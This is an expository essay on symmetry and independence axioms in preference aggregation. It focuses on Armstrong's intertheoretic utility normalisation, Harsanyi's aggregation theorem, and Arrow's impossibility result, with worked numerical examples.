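# Symmetry Assumptions in Preference Aggregation over Structured Strategies

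## Combining utility functions that have no common scale

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning several sets of preferences into one. A committee faces it when its members rank the same proposals differently, and so does a person who has to act while partly believing each of two moral theories. Economists and philosophers often write preferences as utility functions, which assign a number to each option, and look for a rule that combines the functions. The numbers in different functions share no unit, so the rule has to rest on axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Some of these axioms are symmetry assumptions, which require that some feature of the problem, such as who holds which preference or what an option is called, make no difference to the result. Symmetry between options is easy to accept when the options are just names on a ballot, but harder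 when each option is a plan with several parts.

### Why a utility function has no unit

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the standard account of utility, which is based on an agent's preferences over lotteries. A lottery yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, outcome x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. If the agent's preferences satisfy their axioms, some function U gives each lottery an expected utility, p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + …, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher one. As Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, the formula still represents the agent's preferences if aU + b replaces U, where a is any positive number and b is any number, but not if any other function does.

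Suppose Alice likes option A best and option C least, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Then B lies 60% of the way from C to A on her utility scale. Her choices determine only this relative position, so the values 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C describe her preferences correctly, but so do 1,000, 600 and 0, or 11, 7 and 1. All the functions that describe the same preferences form a utility class, written [u] for any member u.

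The lack of a common scale becomes a problem when a second person is involved. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example that, from the utility functions alone, the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob is meaningless. Suppose Alice assigns values of 10, 6 and 0 to A, B and C, while Bob has the opposite preferences and assigns 0, 6 and 10. Adding the two functions gives totals of 10, 12 and 10, so B wins. But values of 0, 18 and 30 would represent Bob's preferences equally well, and the totals would then be 10, 24 and 30, so C would win. Tripling Alice's values instead makes A win. In general, B wins only if the multiplier on Alice's function is between two thirds and one and a half times the multiplier on Bob's, and neither person's choices give any information about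 that ratio. Adding a constant to either function doesn't affect which option wins, because it raises every option's total equally.

### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

It might seem that adding utilities was the mistake. The best-known argument for adding them comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem has three premises. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. So do the preferences of a social observer, whoever makes judgements on behalf of the group. And the observer respects unanimity, the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries the observer is too, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. It follows that the observer's utility function W is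 a weighted sum of the individuals' functions,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

with positive weights.

If two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer is too. The observer's valuation can therefore depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each individual's expected utility in the proportions of the mixture. It averages the observer's in the same way, because the observer also maximises expected utility. A function that preserves these averages for every mixture is a weighted sum plus a constant.

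The premises do not fix the weights. Halving U₁ and doubling a₁ leaves W unchanged, so a statement such as "Alice and Bob have equal weight" has no meaning until someone chooses a utility function from each person's class. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conclusion without weights, because a suitable choice of individual functions absorbs them. This version of the theorem has the same content as the weighted one. Harsanyi recognized that the weights were not fixed and accepted in 1955 that each observer would use a personal set.

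Harsanyi's second argument imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society, with that member's preferences. This observer would average everyone's utility, giving each person a weight of 1/n. Mongin and Pivato point out that the equal weights still mean nothing without some restriction on which utility functions count, because one can rewrite the term U₁/n as any positive weight times a rescaled version of U₁.

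A separate and more famous dispute, between Harsanyi and the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is about whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures well-being even within one life. Greaves defends Harsanyi on this question, arguing that the dispute is largely about what the word "well-being" meant before decision theory existed. But Greaves finds the criticism of the weights "well taken", because comparing gains between people requires a standard for when a gain to one equals a gain to another, and separate preference orderings do not provide one.

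### One agent with rival hypotheses about its values

A person unsure which moral theory is true can use the same arithmetic, treating each theory as a utility function and weighting it by their degree of belief in it. Philosophers call comparisons between theories intertheoretic, as opposed to interpersonal. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats the two problems as formally analogous. Harsanyi's result also carries over to a single agent. *A fungibility theorem* argues that an agent with several values of its own should maximise the expectation of a linear combination of them.

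When utility functions have no common scale, averaging their raw values can let a theory the agent barely believes determine its choice. An agent might be 99% confident in average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average well-being, and 1% confident in total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. In an empty universe, it can create either one person with well-being 10 or a thousand people with well-being 1 each. Weighted by credence, the first option scores 10 and the second scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so the agent chooses the second, which only total utilitarianism favors. Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives a more extreme example, "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average well-being by two to the power of the population. If the agent can also create ten thousand people, a credence of one in a billion in that theory is enough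 to outweigh the others.

The single-agent problem is also simpler to study. People who must agree can threaten each other, trade, or misreport what they want, so a theory of aggregation gets mixed with a theory of bargaining. Armstrong gave the absence of anyone to extort as the reason for starting with the single-agent case in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* (2017), which grew out of work with Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Will MacAskill.

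### Armstrong's framework

The framework consists of a finite set S of strategies, a set of utility classes, a distribution p that gives each class its weight, and a rule f. Given S and p, the rule returns one utility class, f(S, p), which represents what the agent should pursue all things considered. The weights stay fixed, so the agent never learns anything new about its own values. Armstrong gives no weight to constant functions, which rate every strategy alike, and treats two classes as the same if they agree on every strategy in S.

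A strategy, or policy, is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An outcome is a way the world might turn out. The agent picks a strategy but only influences the outcome, and the utility of a strategy is the expected utility of the outcomes it might lead to. A utility function can therefore have a smaller range over strategies than over outcomes. If one theory assigns some paradise a utility of 1,000 but no strategy makes that paradise more than 1% likely, the paradise adds at most 10 to the value of any strategy. Armstrong takes S as the domain because strategies are what the agent controls, though some of his readers thought outcomes the more natural choice.

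Most of the work goes into normalisation, a way of picking one function from each class so that the chosen functions can be added. A normalisation is individual if the choice for each class depends on that class and on S alone. Writing h([u]) for the chosen function, the rule is then

f(S, p) = [ p([u])·h([u]) + p([v])·h([v]) + … ].

A collective normalisation may also depend on the other classes and their weights. The Nash bargaining solution is the standard example. Two parties with a fallback choose the option, or lottery over options, that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. This gives the same result as maximising the sum of their utilities after dividing each party's utility by that party's gain at the solution. Each party's gain depends partly on what the other wants, so the scale of each party's utility does too.

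### Five ways to fix the scale

*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, the companion post to the simple theory, lists five individual normalisations. Each one scales a utility function so that some measure of how widely the function varies over S equals 1.

- Range normalisation uses the gap between the best and the worst value.
- Max-mean normalisation uses the gap between the best value and the average.
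- Mean-min normalisation uses the gap between the average and the worst value.
- Mean difference normalisation uses the average absolute gap between the values of two strategies drawn independently at random.
- Variance normalisation uses the average squared distance from the mean.

Every method except the range method needs a probability distribution over strategies to define an average. When the strategy set S is finite, the default is to weight each strategy equally.

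In one example, two equally weighted utility functions, u and v, assign values to four strategies, A, B, C and D. The values of u are 30, 6, 0 and 0, with mean 9 and variance 153. The values of v are 0, 25, 30 and 1, with mean 14 and variance 185.5. Doubling a function quadruples its variance, so the right divisor for putting the functions on a common scale is the square root of the variance.

| Normalisation | Divide u by | Divide v by | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Best |
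|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | B |
| Max-mean | 21 | 16 | 1.43 | 1.85 | 1.88 | C |
| Mean-min | 9 | 14 | 3.33 | 2.45 | 2.14 | A |
| Mean difference | 12 | 14.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.11 | A |
| Variance | 12.37 | 13.62 | 2.43 | 2.32 | 2.20 | A |

Strategy D never exceeds 0.08. The choice among the other three depends on the normalisation. Because u has one high value and three low ones, its mean is close to its minimum. Max-mean therefore divides u by a large number and reduces its influence, while mean-min does the reverse.

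The max-mean gap is how much utility an agent wholly ignorant of its own utility function would give up to learn it, since without that information it could only pick a strategy at random. Armstrong finds this the most appealing of the five methods and sees little meaning in mean-min, the gap between a random policy and the worst one. Range normalisation is the basis of relative utilitarianism in economics, which *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. Defenders of variance normalisation claim that it gives every person or theory an equal say. Armstrong and his collaborators found no method that beat the others on every count.

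A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested another method besides these five: scaling every theory so that one extra dollar has the same value under each. This would stop far-fetched best and worst cases from driving ordinary decisions, but the commenter acknowledged that a theory that gives money almost no value would get an enormous multiplier. Armstrong replied that the value of a dollar reflects only local properties of a utility function, so two very similar functions could get very different weights.

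### Where symmetry comes in

All five methods agree in the case of Alice and Bob, whose utility functions have values 10, 6, 0 and 0, 6, 10. These are the same three values in a different order, so the functions have the same range, mean and variance, and B ranks first at equal weights. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, tried to show that this agreement is not a coincidence. If some permutation of the strategies turns u into v, one can make a second copy of the strategy set and define a single utility function w on it. The agent can then regard itself as certain of w and unsure only how the original strategies correspond to the copies. This is ordinary uncertainty about consequences, which expected utility already handles, and it leads to maximising p([u])u + p([v])v with no rescaling.

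A reader posting as owencb suspected that the argument's conclusion was too strong for its stated assumptions and that the initial pairing of strategies with copies hid another assumption. Armstrong answered that every other pairing yields the same recommendation. That answers the objection about the pairing, but the argument still assumes that two functions with the same list of values differ only in how the strategies are labelled.

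That premise is close to an axiom that *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* explicitly adopts and calls symmetry. Under this axiom, the labels of the strategies and the details of how the agent carries them out do not matter. All five normalisations satisfy it. In the 2017 discussion under the post, a commenter rejected symmetry and leaned towards a rival axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, on which the ranking of some options may not depend on other options. The commenter was surer that symmetry was wrong than that independence was right, and argued that real strategies have "a significant amount of internal structure" that an arbitrary permutation fails to preserve. For example, a plan for tomorrow may have one part for rain and another for sunshine, and a permutation that shuffles whole plans can scramble the parts. If the objection is sound, an aggregation rule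 need not treat every reshuffling of the strategies as a mere relabelling, and the remaining question is which reshufflings it must respect.

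## Symmetry and isomorphism invariance

The symmetry axiom in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* sets the most demanding standard: a rule has to respect every reshuffling of the strategies. Stating it exactly takes some notation. A permutation σ of S is a one-to-one map from S onto itself. Given a utility function u on S, the function u∘σ assigns to each strategy s the value u(σ(s)), so it has the same values as u but attaches them to different strategies. Let p∘σ be the distribution that gives [u∘σ] whatever weight p gives [u]. Full symmetry is the condition that, for every σ and every p,

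f(S, p∘σ) = f(S, p)∘σ.

If every utility function swaps its values for strategies A and B, the aggregate must do the same, and a rule that recommended A must now recommend B. Armstrong's post refers to "a stable permutation" without defining the term. He then explains that labels don't matter, which suggests that every permutation counts, and the commenter who objected to the axiom also read it that way.

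For a rule that normalises each utility class individually, full symmetry means that the scale of a function may depend on its list of values but not on which strategy has which value. Suppose that, for some permutation σ of the strategies, the rule gave u∘σ a scale k times that of u. Then k would have to be the same for every utility function, because otherwise permuting the inputs would change their relative scales. But applying σ enough times returns every strategy to its starting place and the scale to its original value, so some power of k equals 1. Since k is positive, k = 1.

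### Matching one strategy set with another

Full symmetry only compares problems that share a strategy set, so it does not constrain how a rule's treatment of one set relates to its treatment of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that majority rule for two people and majority rule for three are different mathematical objects. In the same way, f(S₁, ·) and f(S₂, ·) are separate functions until some axiom links them.

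The commenter who preferred independence to symmetry proposed such a link, on the grounds that anyone who accepts symmetry should probably accept a stronger condition. Isomorphism invariance requires that, for every one-to-one map ρ from S₁ onto S₂ and every distribution p over utility classes on S₂,

f(S₂, p)∘ρ = f(S₁, p∘ρ).

If S₁ lists some plans in English and S₂ lists the same plans in French, the rule must give corresponding results for both. The same holds for quite different plans if some one-to-one matching between them makes the utilities agree. Full symmetry is the special case in which S₁ and S₂ are both S and ρ is a permutation σ.

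The converse fails. Consider a rule that uses range normalisation on any set containing a strategy named "a" and variance normalisation on every other set. Permuting a set doesn't change its members, so the rule applies the same normalisation before and after. Since both normalisations satisfy full symmetry, the rule does too. Now take the two equally weighted utility functions with values 30, 6, 0, 0 and 0, 25, 30, 1, for which range normalisation favoured the second strategy and variance normalisation the first. If the strategies are named a, b, c and d, the rule recommends b. If they are named w, x, y and z, it recommends w, the counterpart of a. The rule therefore gives different answers to two problems that differ only in the names of their strategies.

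A rule that satisfies full symmetry on every set is isomorphism invariant if the isomorphism equation holds for at least one matching between each pair of equal-sized sets. Let ρ be such a matching from S₁ to S₂. Any other matching from S₁ to S₂ is ρ∘σ for some permutation σ of S₁. Then f(S₂, p)∘ρ∘σ = f(S₁, p∘ρ)∘σ by assumption, and this equals f(S₁, p∘ρ∘σ) by full symmetry, so the equation holds for every matching.

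Logicians found the same gap in permutation invariance. Alfred Tarski proposed that a notion is logical if it is unchanged by every permutation of the objects under discussion. By this test, "everything" and "is identical with" are logical, but "horse" is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* describes Vann McGee's counterexample, "wombat disjunction", a connective that works like "or" if the domain contains wombats and like "and" if it doesn't. It passes the test because no permutation of a domain adds or removes a wombat. McGee and Gila Sher excluded such connectives by requiring invariance under one-to-one maps between different domains of the same size. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Logical Constants* records McGee's acknowledgement that this still lets a connective behave differently on domains of different sizes. Isomorphism invariance has the same limit.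 It permits a rule that uses range normalisation when the number of strategies is even and variance normalisation when it is odd, and only an axiom about adding or removing strategies could exclude that.

Armstrong responded to the proposal by saying that isomorphism invariance made sense, but that the post's version was meant to emphasise the inner structure of S. This reason is puzzling because, on the natural reading, the symmetry axiom ignores any inner structure of S.

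### Anonymity, neutrality and rescaling

Several familiar conditions resemble full symmetry. Anonymity, for example, requires the result to stay the same when the people are permuted, as when two voters exchange ballots. Armstrong's framework has a version of anonymity built in, because p records how much weight each utility class carries but not who holds it.

Neutrality requires that permuting the candidates on every ballot permutes the winner in the same way. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, writes this as r(σ(P)) = σ(r(P)), where P is the list of ballots and r(P) is the winner. The condition has the same form as full symmetry, with rankings in place of utility classes, but the output is a single candidate. Suppose there are two voters, one who ranks candidate 1 above candidate 2 and one who ranks them the other way round. Swapping the candidates' names swaps the two ballots,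 so anonymity requires the same winner as before, while neutrality requires the other candidate to win. No rule that always selects a single winner can satisfy both. An aggregation rule in Armstrong's sense avoids this conflict because it returns a utility class, which can express indifference. If the voters assign the two candidates values of 1, 0 and 0, 1 and have equal weights, the rule returns indifference.

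The two conditions also need different defences. Neutrality in an election is partly justified by fairness to candidates, but we don't owe fairness to strategies, so full symmetry has to rest on the claim that labels carry no relevant information. Labels sometimes do carry such information. For example, a jury rule that requires a two-thirds majority to convict violates neutrality, and the *Social Choice Theory* entry allows that a presumption of innocence, which makes acquittal the default, may justify this.

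A permutation moves values from one strategy to another, whereas rescaling changes the values themselves. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, classify rules by which rescalings leave their rankings unchanged. Under their axiom CN, for cardinal and non-comparable utility, the group's ranking must stay the same when each person i's function uᵢ becomes αᵢ + βᵢuᵢ, with any αᵢ and any positive βᵢ. A planner bound by CN therefore cannot compare one person's gains with another's. Their axiom IOU requires this invariance only when β is the same for everyone, though the αᵢ may differ, so the planner can compare gains. These axioms specify what information the utilities carry. Armstrong's framework satisfies CN automatically because f takes utility classes as inputs.

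Neither property implies the other. Adding up the raw numbers people report satisfies full symmetry, but doubling one person's numbers can change the answer. The proposal to scale every theory so that an extra dollar has the same value under each undoes any such doubling, but it violates full symmetry by giving the options of having and not having the dollar a special role.

### The permutation argument

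Armstrong's April 2017 argument starts with two equally weighted utility functions, u and v, and a permutation σ of the strategies that exchanges them: u(s) = v(σ(s)) for every strategy s, and σ is its own inverse. Armstrong reasons that nothing then distinguishes u from v, so the agent should maximise u + v. Full symmetry supports this because applying σ swaps u and v, which leaves the inputs unchanged, so it must leave the output unchanged too. Among positively weighted sums of u and v, only those with equal weights have this property.

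Armstrong calls this kind of symmetry "very fragile", because it gives no guidance when the weights are 49% and 51%. In that case, full symmetry requires only that swapping the weights reflect the output. One rule that meets this requirement range-normalises u and v and multiplies each by the square of its weight. It correctly returns u + v in the mirror case, but at 49% and 51% it favors v by more than the difference in credence.

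The argument's main example has no mirror symmetry. It uses two functions on five strategies that look unrelated, but after rescaling and adding constants, both take the values −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. Four of the five strategies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well on both functions and better on one. The following arrangement fits that description.

| Strategy | u | v | u + v | ρ sends it to |
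|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The permutation ρ in the last column satisfies v(s) = u(ρ(s)). Applying ρ to v produces a third function, so ρ doesn't exchange u and v.

The recasting uses the second copy of the strategy set, S′. Let i be the map that sends each strategy to its copy, and let w(i(s)) = u(s). Since v(s) = u(ρ(s)), we have v(s) = w(i(ρ(s))). So u and v are both w composed with different maps, and the agent is unsure only about which map is right. It is i with probability p([u]) and i∘ρ with probability p([v]). For example, strategy 3 goes to copy 3, worth 2, under i, and to copy 2, worth 3, under i∘ρ.

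The expected value of w for strategy s is

p([u])·w(i(s)) + p([v])·w(i(ρ(s))) = p([u])u(s) + p([v])v(s).

The agent maximises this sum whatever the weights are. In the table, strategy 3 is best when u has a weight between 1/4 and 5/7.

For rules with individual normalisation, this conclusion already follows from full symmetry, which forces them to give the same scale to functions with the same list of values. The recasting adds something only against collective rules, where the scale of one function may depend on the other. In Nash bargaining, for example, the gains under strategy 3, measured from each function's worst value, are 3 for u and 4 for v, and their product, 12, is the highest that any strategy or lottery achieves. The solution therefore corresponds to maximising u/3 + v/4, which ranks strategy 2 above strategy 4, while u + v ranks them the other way. Yet this version of Nash bargaining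 satisfies isomorphism invariance, because it uses only the pairs of utilities. The symmetry axioms alone therefore do not yield the argument's conclusion, and the argument also needs the step from uncertainty about values to uncertainty about consequences. Armstrong claimed only that the result was suggestive, because a general system could normalise individually on permutation problems and collectively on all others.

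### Something for nothing

Owen Cotton-Barratt, posting as owencb, suspected Armstrong of "getting something for nothing" and guessed that the hidden assumption was in the map i.

In Armstrong's reply, for any other pairing j, we can define a new function w′ on the copies by w′(j(s)) = u(s). The uncertainty is now between the maps j and j∘ρ, and the expected value of strategy s is again p([u])u(s) + p([v])v(s), which does not depend on how the copies are named.

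The assumption can also lie in the choice of normalisation, as a later forum exchange shows. In *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, Chris_Leong (2019) asked whether an agent that discovers that apples are twice as valuable could simply pretend to have received twice as many. Scott Garrabrant answered with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, a human life and a chicken's life have the same value, and under the second, the human life is worth a million times more. If a human life counts as 1 under both, then on average a human is worth about two chickens. If a chicken's life counts as 1 under both, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens. Garrabrant concluded, and Armstrong agreed, that one can treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty, but only after choosing a normalisation.

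In the permutation argument, the agent makes that choice by treating u and v as a single function w, which fixes how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other. The functions v and 2v represent the same preferences, but only v is a relabelled version of u, so only v fits this recasting. The matching lists of values justify the recasting only if nothing else about the strategies bears on how much is at stake. The argument therefore depends on the premise that a strategy has no identity beyond its utilities.

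The copies in S′ show that the argument needs strategies to be interchangeable between positions on a scale of value. An agent torn between moral theories may know exactly what strategy 3 will do and be uncertain only about how good that is. So copy 2 and copy 3 can't be events in the world that strategy 3 might bring about, and must instead be positions on that scale.

Suppose instead that strategy 2 is inaction, and that the agent scales each theory by the most it could gain over inaction, which is 0.5 for u and 3 for v. The scaled totals are 6.67 for strategy 1, 6.17 for strategy 2 and 5 for strategy 3, so the agent picks strategy 1, not strategy 3. One reason to dislike this rule is that it magnifies any theory that inaction nearly satisfies. But the rule isn't incoherent, and the recasting gives no argument against it, because ρ sends strategy 2 to strategy 4 and so discards the one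 fact about strategy 2 that the rule uses, namely that it is the default. Someone who thinks the default matters would accept only permutations that keep it in place.

### Deriving indifference to labels

d'Aspremont and Gevers derive a version of the premise, which they call extended neutrality, from two other axioms: the strong Pareto principle, and an independence axiom under which the group's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. Suppose that everyone's utilities for x and y in one situation match their utilities for w and z in another, where the group prefers w to z. In a third situation where all four options have these utilities, the group still prefers w to z, by independence. By Pareto, it is indifferent between x and w, and between y and z, so it prefers x to y. By independence again, it also prefers x to y in the first situation, so its ranking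 depends on people's utilities for the options and not on the options' labels.

This proof is elegant but offers Armstrong little help. When utilities have no common scale, Arrow's theorem shows that only dictatorships satisfy the same two axioms. The proof also assumes that the rule accepts every assignment of utilities to options, including the invented third situation. If the options are plans with parts, some assignments may be impossible.

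Other results derive the same indifference to labels without dictatorship. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, give six axioms for measuring how far an option falls short of the best available, none of which concerns the names of options. The only measure that satisfies them, up to a choice of unit, adds up utilities after scaling each person's function by its range over the Pareto-optimal options, so it does not depend on names. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists neutrality as an extra property that both of its rules satisfy. Polyakov (2026), in *What aggregation rules can be classified as logical concepts?*, derives neutrality from a variant of Tarski's criterion. The result covers finite sets of at least five options and rules that settle each pair by the choices people make within that pair. If such a rule preserves some non-trivial family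 of restricted sets of preferences, and the family singles out no option, then the rule must be neutral.

These derivations are good evidence that indifference to labels fits well with other attractive axioms. They are weaker evidence about strategies, because they begin with options that have no parts. A main example in Gonczarowski and Segev is a game in which each option is a combination of the players' strategies, but their model treats each combination as a bare element of a set. The model therefore discards everything that distinguishes the combinations, apart from people's preferences, before any axiom applies.

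The debate about logic suggests that an objector has to justify protecting a particular structure. The phrase "it has always been the case that" fails Tarski's test if the permutations may reorder moments in time, but passes if they must preserve the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one then has to explain why temporal order deserves protection when other structure does not. It adds that requiring invariance under all permutations also needs a justification, since stricter tests than Tarski's exist. For strategies, the structure the commenter would protect is the way a plan divides into responses to different observations.

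## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and its clash with symmetry

The commenter who objected to scrambling plans preferred a different axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The name refers to at least two conditions, which economists have often confused.

### Two conditions with one name

Menu independence requires that removing options from the menu (the set of options on offer) leave the ranking of the rest unchanged. In Armstrong's notation, if S′ is a subset of S, then f(S′, p) must rank the strategies in S′ exactly as f(S, p) does. Arrow's condition instead keeps the menu fixed and varies the preferences. If each individual's preference between x and y is the same in two situations, the group must rank x and y the same way in both, however anyone ranks the other options.

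The Borda count, which awards points for position on each ballot, shows the difference between menu independence and Arrow's condition. With four candidates, first place earns four points, second three, third two and last one. If one voter ranks the candidates A, C, D, B and two voters rank them B, A, C, D, then A gets 10 points, B gets 9, C gets 7 and D gets 4. Now suppose C and D die. If the officials keep the old totals, A still beats B, as menu independence requires. But A's lead depends on where the first voter placed B relative to C and D. Had that ballot read A, B, C, D, B would have won with 11 points, although every voter would still rank A and B in the same order. So keeping the old totals violates Arrow's condition. If the officials instead strike out C and D and recount, B wins by 5 points to 4, which violates menu independence.

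Arrow used a candidate's death to motivate independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that the example doesn't seem to fit the condition, because a death changes which candidates are available but not anyone's preferences. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with one about changes in the available alternatives, though other scholars disagree.

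Arrow originally required that the group's choice from a menu depend only on people's preferences within that menu. The recount satisfies this requirement. But Arrow also assumed that the same group ranking applies to every menu, which *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* identifies as an unstated axiom of menu independence. Together, the two requirements yield the condition on pairs, because the group's ranking of x and y on a large menu must match its ranking on the menu {x, y}, and that ranking may depend only on people's preferences between x and y.

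The same thing happens in Armstrong's framework. It treats two utility classes as identical if they agree on S, so nothing outside S can affect the result. Adding menu independence therefore also imposes Arrow's condition. On a menu of two strategies, a utility class records only which strategy is better, because any positive gap can be rescaled to 1. So a rule that satisfies menu independence must rank each pair by the weight on either side and ignore how much is at stake.

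John Nash's bargaining theory has a third axiom with the same name. It constrains which option is chosen, not how the rejected ones are ranked. If the parties would choose x from a set of options, they must also choose x from any subset that contains it and has the same fallback. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* classifies this as a form of menu independence.

### A three-strategy proof

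Suppose that u and v have equal weight and assign the following values.

| Strategy | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

Swapping A and C turns u into v and v into u. Since the weights are equal, the swap leaves the inputs unchanged, so full symmetry requires the aggregate W to stay unchanged too. Therefore W(A) = W(C). Armstrong calls this kind of exact symmetry the "one clear and easy case".

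An even lottery between A and C has an expected value of 1 under both functions, while B has a value of 1.5 under both, so B ranks above the lottery by the Pareto principle. Because W is a utility function over lotteries, the lottery's value under W is ½W(A) + ½W(C), which equals both W(A) and W(C). Therefore B ranks strictly above A and C.

Deleting C leaves the menu {A, B}, on which u favours B by 1.5 and v favours A by 0.5. The sizes of these gaps mean nothing without a common scale, so the two classes are "B is better" and "A is better", with equal weight. Swapping A and B exchanges the classes, so full symmetry requires a tie. Deleting C has turned a strict preference for B over A into indifference, which violates menu independence.

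Arrow's condition also fails, even if C stays on the menu. Let u give A, B and C the values 0, 1 and 0.5, and let v give them 1, 0 and 0.5. Swapping A and B again exchanges the two functions, so A and B tie. But u still ranks B above A and v still ranks A above B, as they did when B won.

The proof doesn't use any particular normalisation, so it applies to collective methods as well as individual ones. It does require that u and v have no common unit. If they already shared one, B would beat A by 3 to 2 on both menus.

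Nash's solution treats the two parties symmetrically and still satisfies Nash's own independence axiom. Suppose the fallback is worth 0 to both parties on every menu. The product of the gains is then 2.25 for B and 0 for A and C, and no lottery has a higher product than B, so the parties choose B whether or not C is available. The fallback gives each utility function a fixed reference point, and relative to that point A and B are not mirror images. However, on the menu {A, C}, Nash's solution selects the even lottery, with a product of 1, over either A or C, with products of 0. Nobody who maximises expected utility strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* uses a similar wage-bargaining case to show that Nash's rule can't come from a planner who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

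Armstrong keeps symmetry and gives up independence. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* notes the clash and turns to weaker axioms about irrelevant observations. When the commenter objected, Armstrong pointed to a picture proof of the clash and asked what was wrong with it. The commenter thought the proof was correct but relied on symmetry, the axiom in dispute. That reply is fair, since a proof that two axioms conflict doesn't show which one to drop. But the commenter rejected symmetry because arbitrary permutations destroy the structure of plans, and A, B and C may have no such structure. They could be three possible responses to a single observation, in which case swapping two of them only renames actions. The commenter would then need another reason to reject symmetry, or would have to give up independence anyway.

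### What it costs to keep independence

Rejecting symmetry altogether wouldn't save independence either, because of Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem imposes five conditions on rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking.

- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its output must be a ranking, perhaps with ties but without cycles.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so must the group.
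- The group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how individuals rank x and y.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.

With more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair, for example, satisfies Arrow's condition but can produce a cycle. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

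None of the five conditions requires a rule to ignore labels, so the theorem applies even to a rule that favours the status quo or treats each pair of options differently.

Arrow's framework uses only rankings. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that adding information about the strength of preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility unless strengths can also be compared between people. The two-strategy menu shows why, since a utility function without a common scale adds nothing to a ranking of two options. Paul Samuelson had conjectured that Arrow's result would still hold if the group's preferences also took the form of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, showed that it does with an added continuity axiom but not without one. Armstrong's framework also requires the aggregate to vary continuously with the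 weighted collection of utility classes, so dropping continuity is not much of an escape there. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* proves an impossibility without any continuity axiom on the rule, by requiring equal treatment of people instead of just the absence of a dictator.

Armstrong states in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that any normalisation that satisfies both Pareto and independence is dictatorial. For a single agent, a dictatorship means acting on one moral theory and ignoring the rest. An agent with 40% credence in one theory and 30% in each of two others might follow the first, but would then disregard the other two even when they agree with each other.

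The structure of plans also does little to avoid the problem. Consider­ing only plans that differ in how they respond to one observation, Arrow's theorem applies to those responses alone if the agent has at least three of them and the theories may rank them in any way.

Because Arrow's condition clashes with symmetry, it needs a good defence. Arrow argued that one can't observe people's preferences about unavailable options. Others have defended the condition because violating it invites strategic voting. In the Borda example, a voter whose true ranking is A, B, C, D can make A win by moving B to the bottom of the ballot. Neither argument has much force for an agent weighing moral theories, who can work out what each theory implies about hypothetical options and doesn't face strategic voters.

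An example from the economist David Pearce is also a direct case against the condition. Someone must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness and is cured under y but dies under x. Four of the five children prefer x. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* adds four hypothetical options, in each of which one of the other children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. These options are unavailable, but they show how little one toy matters to a child compared with staying alive. Suppose one toy is worth a thousandth of the range between a child's best and worst outcomes. With all six options included, range normalisation gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 4.995, so y wins. With only x and y included, x wins by 4 to 1.

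Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) blames the influence of logical positivism for Arrow's decision to impose the condition on ethical methods of aggregation. Whether or not that history is right, the example shows that preferences about unavailable options can carry information about what is at stake, and Arrow's condition discards that information.

### Outcomes that cannot happen

The commenter's own case for independence was narrower than Arrow's and, I would say, harder to dismiss.

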